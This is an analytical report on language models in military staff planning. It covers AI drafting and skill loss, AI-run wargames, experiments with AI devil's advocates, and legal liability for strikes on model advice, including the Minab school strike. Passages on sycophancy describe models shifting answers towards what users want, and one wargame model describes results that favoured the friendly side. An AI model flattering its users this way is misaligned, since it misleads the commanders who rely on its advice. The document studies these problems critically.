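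Whether officers spend the saved time on thinking depends on the headquarters. The 101st Airborne's captains say their brigade used the time to understand the problem, picture the fight and decide which risks to accept. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025), which promotes AI for staff officers, instead describes a hypothetical major who spot-checks the model's products, makes small edits and leaves at 18:15, in time for dinner and the children's bedtime. An exhausted headquarters may badly need that rest, but it gives the major no practice in planning.

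Cockpit automation is a discouraging precedent. One stated purpose was to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. When the flight computer was navigating, 20% of the answers were unrelated to the flight, compared with 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more errors when they had to navigate without the computer, though this doesn't prove that the wandering caused the errors.

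Weist and Kepley also assume in their reply that drafting is routine work. For a major who has written forty estimates, it probably is. For a new captain, listing the tasks that an order implies but doesn't state may be how he learns that someone has to check a ford before the unit crosses it. Their reply is therefore much more convincing about experienced officers than about junior ones.

A related question is whether officers can judge drafts they never learned to write. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the two groups was largest on questions about debugging, which resembles finding errors in someone else's draft. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI. The company sells an AI coding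 assistant, so the trial's finding goes against its commercial interest.

Some checks, such as confirming that a cited paragraph exists, need little planning skill. Noticing that a task is missing is harder, because the officer has to know what belongs in the plan. According to the three captains, section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the AI's mistakes through "training and discipline, not luck". Most of these chiefs presumably learned to plan before language models were available, so their success doesn't show that the next generation will do as well.

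### A model as the higher headquarters

Language models can also give staffs more practice. At the Command and General Staff College, 61 students spent two weeks acting as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division in a simulated operation, and a model played the corps, the headquarters above the division. Weist writes in Small Wars Journal that the only person representing the corps was a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, who without the model could not have given the students the constant feedback they needed.

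The model produced daily updates on all three divisions in the simulation, reports of damage to the enemy and warnings about enemy artillery near the crossing sites. When the organisers made a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, it generated two new intelligence questions about a gap that might open between the units. It also invented a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division, and the students had to respond.

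In this exercise the model set the problems and the students did the planning, so using it this way could strengthen the skills that a drafting tool might weaken. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the thinking skills that pilots tend to lose. Staffs could practise far more often if, as Weist suggests, even a battalion could run a war game at its home base with a model giving daily guidance, without waiting until a higher headquarters has time to help.

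Weist did not measure whether the students became better planners, and he had no comparison class with a human-run corps. Summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they rarely exceeded three. He warns that too much reliance on AI in exercises could yield "voluminous but shallow products", and students facing 20 pages a day may well use another model to read them. The officer running the corps was also in a poor position to notice a false damage report. By the third day, the system was working partly from its own earlier summaries, so a mistake on day one could have affected the rest of the exercise.

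### What unaided exercises would show

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which organisations are adopting AI. This gap in the evidence applies to the military too. The Pentagon publishes how many people use GenAI.mil, but Washington Technology found little evidence that it monitors how the tools affect users. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason.

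The missing study would test the same staff officers, working without the model, before and after a year of using it. It would need a comparison group because officers also learn from a year's experience, so an unchanged score could mean that they would have improved without the model. Pedersen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with endoscopists, whose skills may improve or decline over time anyway.

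An army is unlikely to take the model away from half of its staffs for a year, but it could let everyone keep the model and have a randomly chosen half of the officers plan one problem a month without it. If scores on a planning test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups would require about 140 officers in each. About 70 would be enough if officers' starting scores had a correlation of 0.7 with their later scores.

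Unaided exercises would also show commanders which officers can plan on their own, whereas an excellent annex is weak evidence that a captain could write one alone. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated their later unaided performance by about 6%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill, depending on whether AI replaced their practice or added to it. Its data are consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI can reveal this difference.

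One bad exercise wouldn't prove a lasting loss of skill. If a staff plans poorly on its first day without the model but recovers by the third, its officers were out of practice, and occasional refreshers would be enough. If it doesn't recover, they need retraining. Junior officers who have always used a model have no earlier scores of their own, so the best benchmark would be previous classes' scores on the same problems.

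To test shared understanding, the organisers could wait until the staff has finished a plan, then ask each officer separately why the staff chose it and which assumption, if wrong, would ruin it. They could then switch off the model, destroy the bridge in the scenario and time how long the staff takes to issue a workable new order. Comparing the times of staffs that had planned with and without a model, after the same change, would show how much the arguing had helped.

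The 101st's captains want units to rehearse planning without their tools, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to keep an "analogue fallback". Such exercises would have to vary. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when Casner and colleagues made instruments fail, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures. Regulators limit how long pilots can go without practice, and for flying on instruments the limit is six months. An army could set a similar limit for planning without a model, but nobody yet knows how long it should be.

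## Dissent and authority in a headquarters that uses AI

An officer who sees a fault in a plan still has to say so, and a more senior officer has to listen. Language models may help find the faults, and an experiment with civilians suggests the models can help small groups share what their members know. There is much less evidence that they make senior people listen. In an experiment that gave some members power over another, the senior members got their way about 80% of the time, and some said they had ignored the model because it was a machine. Two exercises at an American staff college suggest a model can catch things planners overlook, but nobody seems to have compared staff plans made with and without an AI critic.

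### How a headquarters challenges its own plans

Many objections to a plan come from the section chiefs, whose running estimates show whether each field can support a proposed course of action. The brigade's engineer can object without arguing that the colonel's plan is bad, because reporting that the ford will not bear tanks is part of her job. The logistics officer, who has different sources and concerns, may object to the same plan because it needs too much fuel.

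In a war game, someone, usually the intelligence officer, has the job of defeating the plan. A good one will, for example, destroy a simulated bridge when half the lead battalion is across. Larger headquarters may also have a red team, a few people who did not write the plan and whose job is to attack its assumptions. They can ask awkward questions with little risk to themselves because everyone knows that they are supposed to.

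Military custom also expects an officer who disagrees to tell the commander before the decision, and then to carry out a lawful decision as if it were their own. This expectation is probably the least reliable check, because the commander helps to write the performance reports of the people who are supposed to contradict him. On the Vincennes, one officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be commercial, and nobody followed up.

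### What a model's recommendation may change

No study seems to have tested how a model's advice affects disagreement between officers of different rank. Several effects are plausible, but they are guesses.

A model might make it easier for a junior officer to dissent. A captain who thinks the ford is too soft may find it easier to say that the model also flagged the ford than to tell a colonel he is wrong, and the colonel can change his mind without appearing to lose an argument to a captain. But a colonel who prefers the bridge can also rephrase his question until the model recommends it, then show the staff a scored table. Officers who would otherwise have objected may hesitate to challenge the table, and they have not seen the questions that produced it.

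Objecting may also start to look like resistance to data. Normally the planners have to show that their plan will work. If a headquarters treats the model's output as the starting point, an officer who disagrees has to show that the model is wrong. The engineer can do that for the ford by sending someone to test the riverbed. A major who feels that the enemy is too quiet may be drawing on twenty years of experience, but has nothing concrete to offer in reply to a page of reasons.

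Agreement between sections may also become less informative. If the intelligence, logistics and engineer sections all draft their estimates with the same model, the colonel may hear three supporting opinions that come from one source. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat have the same worry about separate headquarters that share models.

### Models as critics in group experiments

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred view, whether or not they believe the objection. People tend to do this half-heartedly and may worry about what their colleagues will think of them, so researchers have tried giving the role to a language model.

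In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 online participants worked in 120 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups received forecasts from a program that was not a language model. The researchers had deliberately trained it on skewed data, and it was right on only about 56% of the test cases. Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the program's forecast or the group's majority view. It either asked three short questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

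Only the critic that opposed the program and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was about 0.13 standard deviations, or very roughly six more correct decisions in a hundred. The p-value was 0.047, and correcting for the four comparisons with critic-free groups would raise it to about 0.19, so the gain could easily be chance. No critic significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong forecasts. The critics of the majority view, which most resemble a red team, had no significant effect on accuracy.

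GPT-3.5 was also a weak debater by current standards. It sometimes repeated itself, and one participant suggested ignoring it: "Let the devil dance by its own". Participants with the most effective critic talked longest but rated their teammates' information less useful than participants without a critic did. Perhaps constant argument made them doubt each other as well as the program.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result from a later experiment, whose task was closer to what section chiefs do. In it, 138 groups of three strangers used text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. The private facts pointed each member towards a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling its facts. A staff faces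 the same difficulty when only the engineer knows about the riverbed and only the logistics officer knows about the road.

In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Its only information about the candidates came from what people typed. A second copy of the model scored each type of message for usefulness, and the system sent one only when the score was high enough, which kept it from interrupting constantly.

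| | No model | Model messages each member privately | Model messages the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate (of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much came from the critic. Nearly all participants with a model saw a summary and most saw a counterargument, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A group also counted as correct, and earned a bonus, only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the model had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether for the best candidate or a wrong one. Some of the gain may therefore have come from holdouts joining the others, which helped when the others were right. In a headquarters, the holdout may be the engineer who knows about the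 ford. The number of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate would show how often joining the others did harm.

Those participants were equals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave their groups something like rank. They put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to make business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors could also award the junior a bonus, so disagreeing with them appeared to carry a risk.

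Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the junior could also message the model privately, and the model rephrased the message and posted it as its own. The seniors didn't know about this private channel. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safest.

| Juniors' average rating, 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's view |
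|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the model raised its own objections, and one said this made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Having the model relay the juniors' ideas had the opposite effect. Juniors watched the seniors pass over those ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues say the model left them largely unchanged.

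Only 12 juniors used each version of the model, and all were role-playing. The seniors' option wasn't wrong, so the experiment shows whose option prevailed but not whether the decisions got worse. It also can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of being outnumbered three to one. A real colonel has far more power over a captain than these seniors had over strangers, but also much more to lose by ignoring a captain who is right.

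The problem with having a language model relay staff officers' objections anonymously seems to be that the commander can't tell who is objecting. An engineer's warning about a river ford, for example, deserves attention because it comes from an engineer. If the model passes it on without her name, the commander loses the best reason to believe it. Anonymity probably suits objections that rest on evidence anyone can check.

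### Models that agree with the user

Language models tend towards sycophancy: they shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe or want. A colonel who asks whether the bridge is the better crossing is therefore likely to hear more reasons for the bridge. In *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), Jonathan Kwik proposes combining better design with better training to address the problem, according to a summary by the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where he works. The Chinese military's official newspaper warned in June 2026 of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to match their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

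*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions of the kind economists study, and some could first consult a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together on average, perhaps because the chatbot still raised enough points they hadn't considered.

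If that result carries over to a staff, consulting the same model could reduce disagreement among officers even while it tells each of them what they want to hear. That would be good if they converged on the right answer. But a commander would have less reason to hold a debate, and an officer who was alone in having a doubt might drop it before the meeting.

Withholding the staff's preferred plan from the model keeps it from anchoring on that plan or simply agreeing with it. A staff can also give the finished plan to a separate model, or to a new session with no record of the earlier conversation, and ask only how the plan could fail. Neither step takes much effort. A proposal in Small Wars Journal (2026) goes further and would design the model itself to be a "Chief Skeptic". It cites the Bay of Pigs invasion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as cases in which organisations suppressed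 criticism they needed.

A model that objects to most plans is of limited use too. Suppose that a quarter of a staff's plans have a serious flaw, and that the model objects to 90% of the flawed plans and 80% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance that the plan is flawed rises only from 25% to about 27%. The colonel learns almost nothing from the fact that the model objected, so someone has to examine the objection itself. "The ford may be too soft after rain" is useful because an engineer can go and look, whereas "The enemy may respond unexpectedly" is true of every plan and doesn't help the staff judge this one.

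The staff could ask another model to sort the good objections from the bad ones, but that may not work well. The finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a reason to leave the judging to people, at least when the available model is weak.

### Language models in the war game

On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model to war-game a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each turn's friendly moves in a spreadsheet. The model worked out the enemy's reaction and returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions, fuel and new intelligence. Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, two instructors who helped run the exercise, wrote about it with four students in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General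 Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal.

On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning the supplies had missed. Raising such problems is a logistics chief's job, and the students learned of this one while they could still change the plan. The model did better here than the Donovan system did in the War College's Pacific game four months earlier, probably in part because the organisers had given the model the scenario, doctrine and probability tables for missile strikes.

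The students also had to correct the model. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, so they made the enemy more lethal. They also revised loss estimates that looked too optimistic. Earlier versions of the system had favoured the friendly side to an unacceptable degree. Officers who already like a plan are the least likely to notice this bias, because the results would confirm what they hoped.

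Williams and colleagues report that the two groups of 16 played nine full turns in under three hours, while teams without AI played one or two. They call this a fivefold gain. If nine is the total for both groups, each group played four or five turns, or two to five times as many as teams without AI. They also count the nine turns as worth 900 because each included hundreds of random simulations. But rerunning a turn with different random outcomes only shows how much luck matters, and doesn't test a new enemy idea as a red team would.

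More turns give people more chances to spot a flaw, if they have time to look. The students checked each report in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so either some of them had read it beforehand or the huddle covered only part of it. Williams and colleagues say that the students with AI identified 40% more risks, but do not explain how the risks were counted. Senior observers thought the finished plans comparable to those of experienced headquarters, but there is no sign that the observers were blinded to which teams had used AI.

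A second exercise at the college, which Thad Weist, Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove described in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, suggests that the friendly bias may come from describing friendly actions to the model in too much detail. For the first course of action, the staff described every friendly action in detail, and the results consistently favoured the friendly side. For the second, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, giving one the same kind of detailed description and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the results from the copy given less detail far more realistic.

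Weist and colleagues think the detail kept the model from reasoning for itself. The long list of friendly actions may instead have acted as a one-sided argument that the model accepted. Either way, the prompt affected the outcome of the battle. The officers who wrote the prompts also judged what was realistic, so the comparison can't show which copy was closer to the truth.

Their article nevertheless recommends the model as a red team because it can think about the enemy "without friendly bias", a claim their own first course of action contradicts. The best evidence for the model as a critic is the turn that exposed the staff's unspoken assumption about weak air and artillery support, but even that was not a deliberate challenge.

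A model can also overlook the same issue as the people using it. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course at the War College used Donovan to help work out how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the model first recommended, so they were not simply copying it. Yet neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator pointed this out at the end and said that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals since it stopped being a popular topic in the news.

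Wilcox and Metcalf base their claim that language models can't reason about events without precedent on this exercise, which supports it poorly. Taiwan must be among the most common subjects in writing about a conflict between the United States and China, so a lack of precedent can't have been the problem. The scenario and the students' papers did not mention Taiwan, and the model probably kept to that material. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anybody asked it what the papers had left out. A current model would quite likely name Taiwan if asked, but the students had no reason to think anything was missing.

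The facilitator noticed because he could compare these students with earlier ones. A headquarters could try to do the same by having a model compare each new plan with past plans for similar missions and list what is missing, though nobody in these accounts tried this.

### Smaller staffs and fewer objectors

Some writers want to redesign the staff around AI. An article published by American University (2025) argues that headquarters have grown until they have "too many cooks in the kitchen", and that AI agents can make the staff smaller and more effective. The most detailed proposal is *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), from the think tank CSIS. It points out that Napoleon's officers would recognise today's division of a staff into sections, and offers three replacements for that structure.

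In the Networked Staff, the sections remain but shrink, and each works through its own AI agent. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents replace the sections and produce competing plans, and the commander or a small command group chooses among them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers guides one set of agents that plans and another that adjusts the plans as conditions change.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the Adaptive Staff came out best, but they based this on ratings by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which judged the designs against three kinds of Chinese campaign, such as a blockade. All three designs depend on AI agents, so ranking them can't show whether any of them would beat an ordinary staff. According to the CSIS summary page for the study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office paid for it, and Strohmeyer is a director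 at Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan. The proposal could still be right, but the study doesn't establish that, and Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves ask for years of experiments.

Richards and Arrington, whose plan for smaller headquarters is more cautious, would begin with the running estimate, where they think large staffs spend much of their time turning streams of information into analysis. This is a sensible place to save labour, but a section chief also forms her own opinion by working on the estimate. An engineer who has not worked through the figures has less basis for an objection, even if she is still included in the discussion.

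The objection to all these designs is that they remove people who might disagree. Suppose that a plan has a flaw and each of five section chiefs has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With only two chiefs it falls to 51%. If AI doubled each remaining chief's chance to 60%, the chance that at least one of the two noticed would be 84%, about the same as with five chiefs before. So a smaller staff need not be worse at catching mistakes, provided the two chiefs notice things independently. They would be less independent if both were reading the same model's estimate.

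A large staff does not guarantee much dissent. Five officers who all wait to hear what the colonel thinks may all give the same opinion. A captain on a staff of six might also speak to the colonel every hour and so find it easier to disagree with him than a captain on a staff of sixty would.

Of the designs, the Relational Staff makes the most room for disagreement, because it gives the commander rival plans by default. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that it could fail if the commander lacks the experience to ask the agents the right questions. The rival plans may also be less different than they look, since the eight models in Last's missile study nearly always chose the same plan. And an agent has no career to risk and no soldiers of its own in the crossing, so its objection carries no personal risk and, as the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study showed, is easy to ignore.

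Wilcox and Metcalf think the weaknesses they saw in language models in 2025 are reason enough not to reorganise staffs yet. Better models will weaken that argument, but it will still be unclear who in a reorganised staff would be left to object.

### Testing whether an AI critic improves plans

A useful experiment would have staffs plan similar missions with and without an AI critic, and have experienced officers rate the plans without knowing which ones involved the critic. Staffs without the critic would need the same extra time to review their own plans. Otherwise the researchers might credit the model with an improvement that came only from the additional review.

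Each staff should plan several missions under different conditions. If half the staffs had the critic and half didn't, the researchers would need about 128 staffs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the ratings. If each staff planned one mission with the critic and one without, in random order, about 34 staffs would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a staff's two scores. With 16 students to a staff, that is 544 people, which a large staff college could manage. A third mission, with an officer from outside the staff as the critic, would show whether the model does better than a human red team or is just easier to find.

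To study rank as well, the researchers could borrow the idea of private facts. Only the engineer, a captain, would be told that the ford is soft, while the colonel would receive information that favours the ford. Everyone would write down a preferred crossing before the discussion, and the researchers would count how often the staff moved away from the colonel's choice. In some missions the colonel's choice should be right, because a critic that talks commanders out of good plans also does harm.

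The critic should not know about the riverbed either. If it did, it could announce that the ford was soft, and the experiment would measure how well the model reads reports. The harder test is whether the critic's questions get the captain to speak, and whether the colonel then changes the plan.

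## Who answers for a decision based on a model's advice

If a commander acts on a model's false advice and civilians die, the commander, the staff and the state may all have to answer for it, but the model can't. Often no court will convict anyone, because most war crimes require that the accused meant to harm civilians or knew it would happen, and a commander who honestly believed the advice did neither.

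### Orders, subordinates and states

Commanders answer first for their own orders. Someone who orders a war crime is as guilty as the soldier who carries it out. But under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime, and so is launching an attack while knowing the harm to them will clearly be excessive. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

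Command responsibility is a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the failure to control those forces. The customary rule, which applies even to states outside the ICC, uses "had reason to know" instead of "should have known". If reports that a battalion is shelling villages sit unread on a colonel's desk, the colonel had reason to know, because the information was available. If the colonel never asked for reports, a court could still convict under Article 28 but probably not under the customary rule.

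A state answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparation when they break the law of war, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had picked the wrong building and the databases they checked did not show the embassy's new address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal thought the aircrew were not responsible. It also thought it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims, and called the second payment voluntary. The bombing is probably the closest precedent for a commander who receives false advice from a model, although in this case the advice came from people.

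A language model is not a subordinate in the legal sense, because it can't commit a crime or be punished. Command responsibility therefore does not cover its errors, but it may cover the people who use the model. A general who learns that a staff is knowingly bombing homes based on an unreliable list, and does nothing, could be guilty under Article 28 of the Rome Statute.

### One false line in an order

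Suppose a model's draft wrongly describes a clinic as an ammunition depot. The brigade's intelligence officer copies the line without opening the report it was based on. The colonel approves an artillery strike, and twelve patients die.

| Who | What someone would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gunners | They knew it was a clinic | No liability |
| Intelligence officer | He knew the line was false or, for a lesser military offence, neglected a duty to check it | Possibly discipline |
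| Colonel | She meant to hit a clinic or, on a broader view, knowingly took that risk | Depends on what warnings she had |
| Division commander | A subordinate committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known | No liability unless a subordinate is guilty |
| Model's developer | It knowingly helped someone commit a crime | Very unlikely |
| State | Its forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target | Possibly reparation |

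The division commander's position shows how there can be a gap in liability. If the false line misled everyone below, no subordinate committed a war crime, so command responsibility doesn't apply. The division commander may have ordered the staff to use the model and cut the time for checking, but would be liable for doing so only if it were an offence in itself.

Ordinary military discipline can cover conduct that the law of war crimes does not. An American court martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for mere neglect, but the penalty is usually far lighter than for a war crime.

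The colonel's case depends on whether she was reckless, meaning that she knowingly took an unjustified risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while ICC judges have generally required more. If an officer had told her last week that the model invents details about buildings, and she signed without asking for a check, she might be guilty by the tribunal's standard but probably not by the ICC's. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a commander who deliberately avoids finding out may still be guilty.

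### When it is reasonable to believe the advice

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, but the judges assessed the situation as it had appeared to him.

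Officers who rely on false advice have the same protection, but they also have a duty to check. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan attacks to "do everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances. If they are unsure whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, including verification.

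The committee that examined the Belgrade bombing also thought that a few failures do not make precautions inadequate if the precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. That would help a commander whose software has a good record. But software that is accurate on average can still do badly on one kind of target. Suppose a system labels 1,000 buildings, 990 of them correctly. Twenty of the labels rely on images more than ten years old, and six of those labels are wrong. The other 980 labels contain only four errors. A commander who knows only that the system is 99% accurate might think it reasonable to skip the checks, but checking those 20 buildings would remove six of the ten errors.

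Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Those figures are old, but a commander who knew them and relied on Maven's labels in a snowstorm would have had a poor defence.

The time available affects which checks are feasible, so an unchecked figure is easier to excuse when the target could drive away. Language models may make this standard stricter, because if a model saves the staff three hours of drafting, an officer will find it harder to argue that nobody had ten minutes to look at a recent photograph.

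Responsibility also depends on whether officers could check the basis of the advice. If a claim links to the paragraph it came from, an officer who did not open the link has little excuse. If a claim has no source, the commander has only the model's output to rely on and ought to know that.

Some advice cannot be checked against a source because it is a judgement. Proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, requires a commander to weigh things that have no common unit. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concludes, in research summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), that decision-support systems lack the capacity to make such judgements. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the rule would still require the commander's judgement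 however good the model. An officer could reasonably rely on a model to estimate how many people live in a street, but would still have to decide whether the target is worth their deaths.

### Ignoring a correct warning

The legal consequences of rejecting a model's correct advice depend on whether the advice identified a target or warned against an attack. If a model correctly identifies an enemy headquarters and a colonel doesn't believe it, she breaks no rule by leaving the headquarters alone, because the law of war permits attacks on military targets but seldom requires them. If she attacks a building despite the model's correct warning that it is a clinic, she may have failed in her duty to verify the target, and the log of the warning would be useful evidence of recklessness.

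A model's warnings may need checking even if most of them are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian, and that a model flags nine of them along with 200 military targets. Only about 4% of its warnings are right, and officers would soon get tired of them. But if each check takes ten minutes, ten analysts could work through all 209 in about three and a half hours, which is feasible for targets that won't move.

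Some people argue that armies should use AI because it spares civilians. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, summarise the proponents' case as more accurate operations and better compliance with the law of war. If these benefits were well established, refusing to use AI might one day look like a failure to take precautions. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which increased. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the software may not have caused the increase.

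### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

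The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed sources. In Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* summarises reports that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school as a military objective, and that nobody had sufficiently checked the label against newer images. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not get through because the computer systems did not share data, according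 to a Los Angeles Times report retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Reports disagree on whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Iran. In March, former military officials blamed people for feeding old data to Maven, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early suspicion of AI wrong. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Anthropic's chief executive later said he did not know whether the company's software had been used to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. But on 15 October Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the inquiry had found bad intelligence, old satellite images and excessive reliance on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency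 Xinhua (惠, 2026, *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”*).

These accounts may be compatible. Even if the software did not itself mistake a school for a factory, people may have trusted it to carry forward a label entered years before and not checked the label again. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say how much people relied on Maven's display, on image recognition or on a language model, so the case is weak evidence about advice from language models.

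In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile but does not mean that the Americans knew it was a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure "beyond mere negligence" and attributing to the United States "the requisite mental element of recklessness". So the finding depends on the broader standard that the Yugoslavia tribunal used. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission named a state, not an individual.

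The White House and the State Department rejected the report, arguing in part that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, is biased. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely. On 20 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would release its own findings "when it's time" (Rupar, 2026, posted the exchange). Bloomberg's sources expected the Pentagon to publish them after the November elections, but it does not appear to have done so.

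The Minab case resembles Belgrade in its outdated data and its reliance on another agency. It differs in a way that matters for the reasonableness test, because the planners in 1999 had the wrong address for an arms agency's headquarters, whereas the Minab school had been there for years and recent images could apparently have revealed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is probably right if someone had time to check, but the approving commander may not have known how old the data were.

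### Is the existing law enough?

Some Israeli legal writers think AI changes nothing fundamental. They argue that the commander remains responsible because of the review in the target room and the rule that only a commander can decide to attack. They still want commanders to know which data a system uses, how it weighs them and where it tends to fail. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, also holds that legal duties rest on people, but it is more cautious. It says software should support human judgement, not replace it, and has warned about losing time to deliberate.

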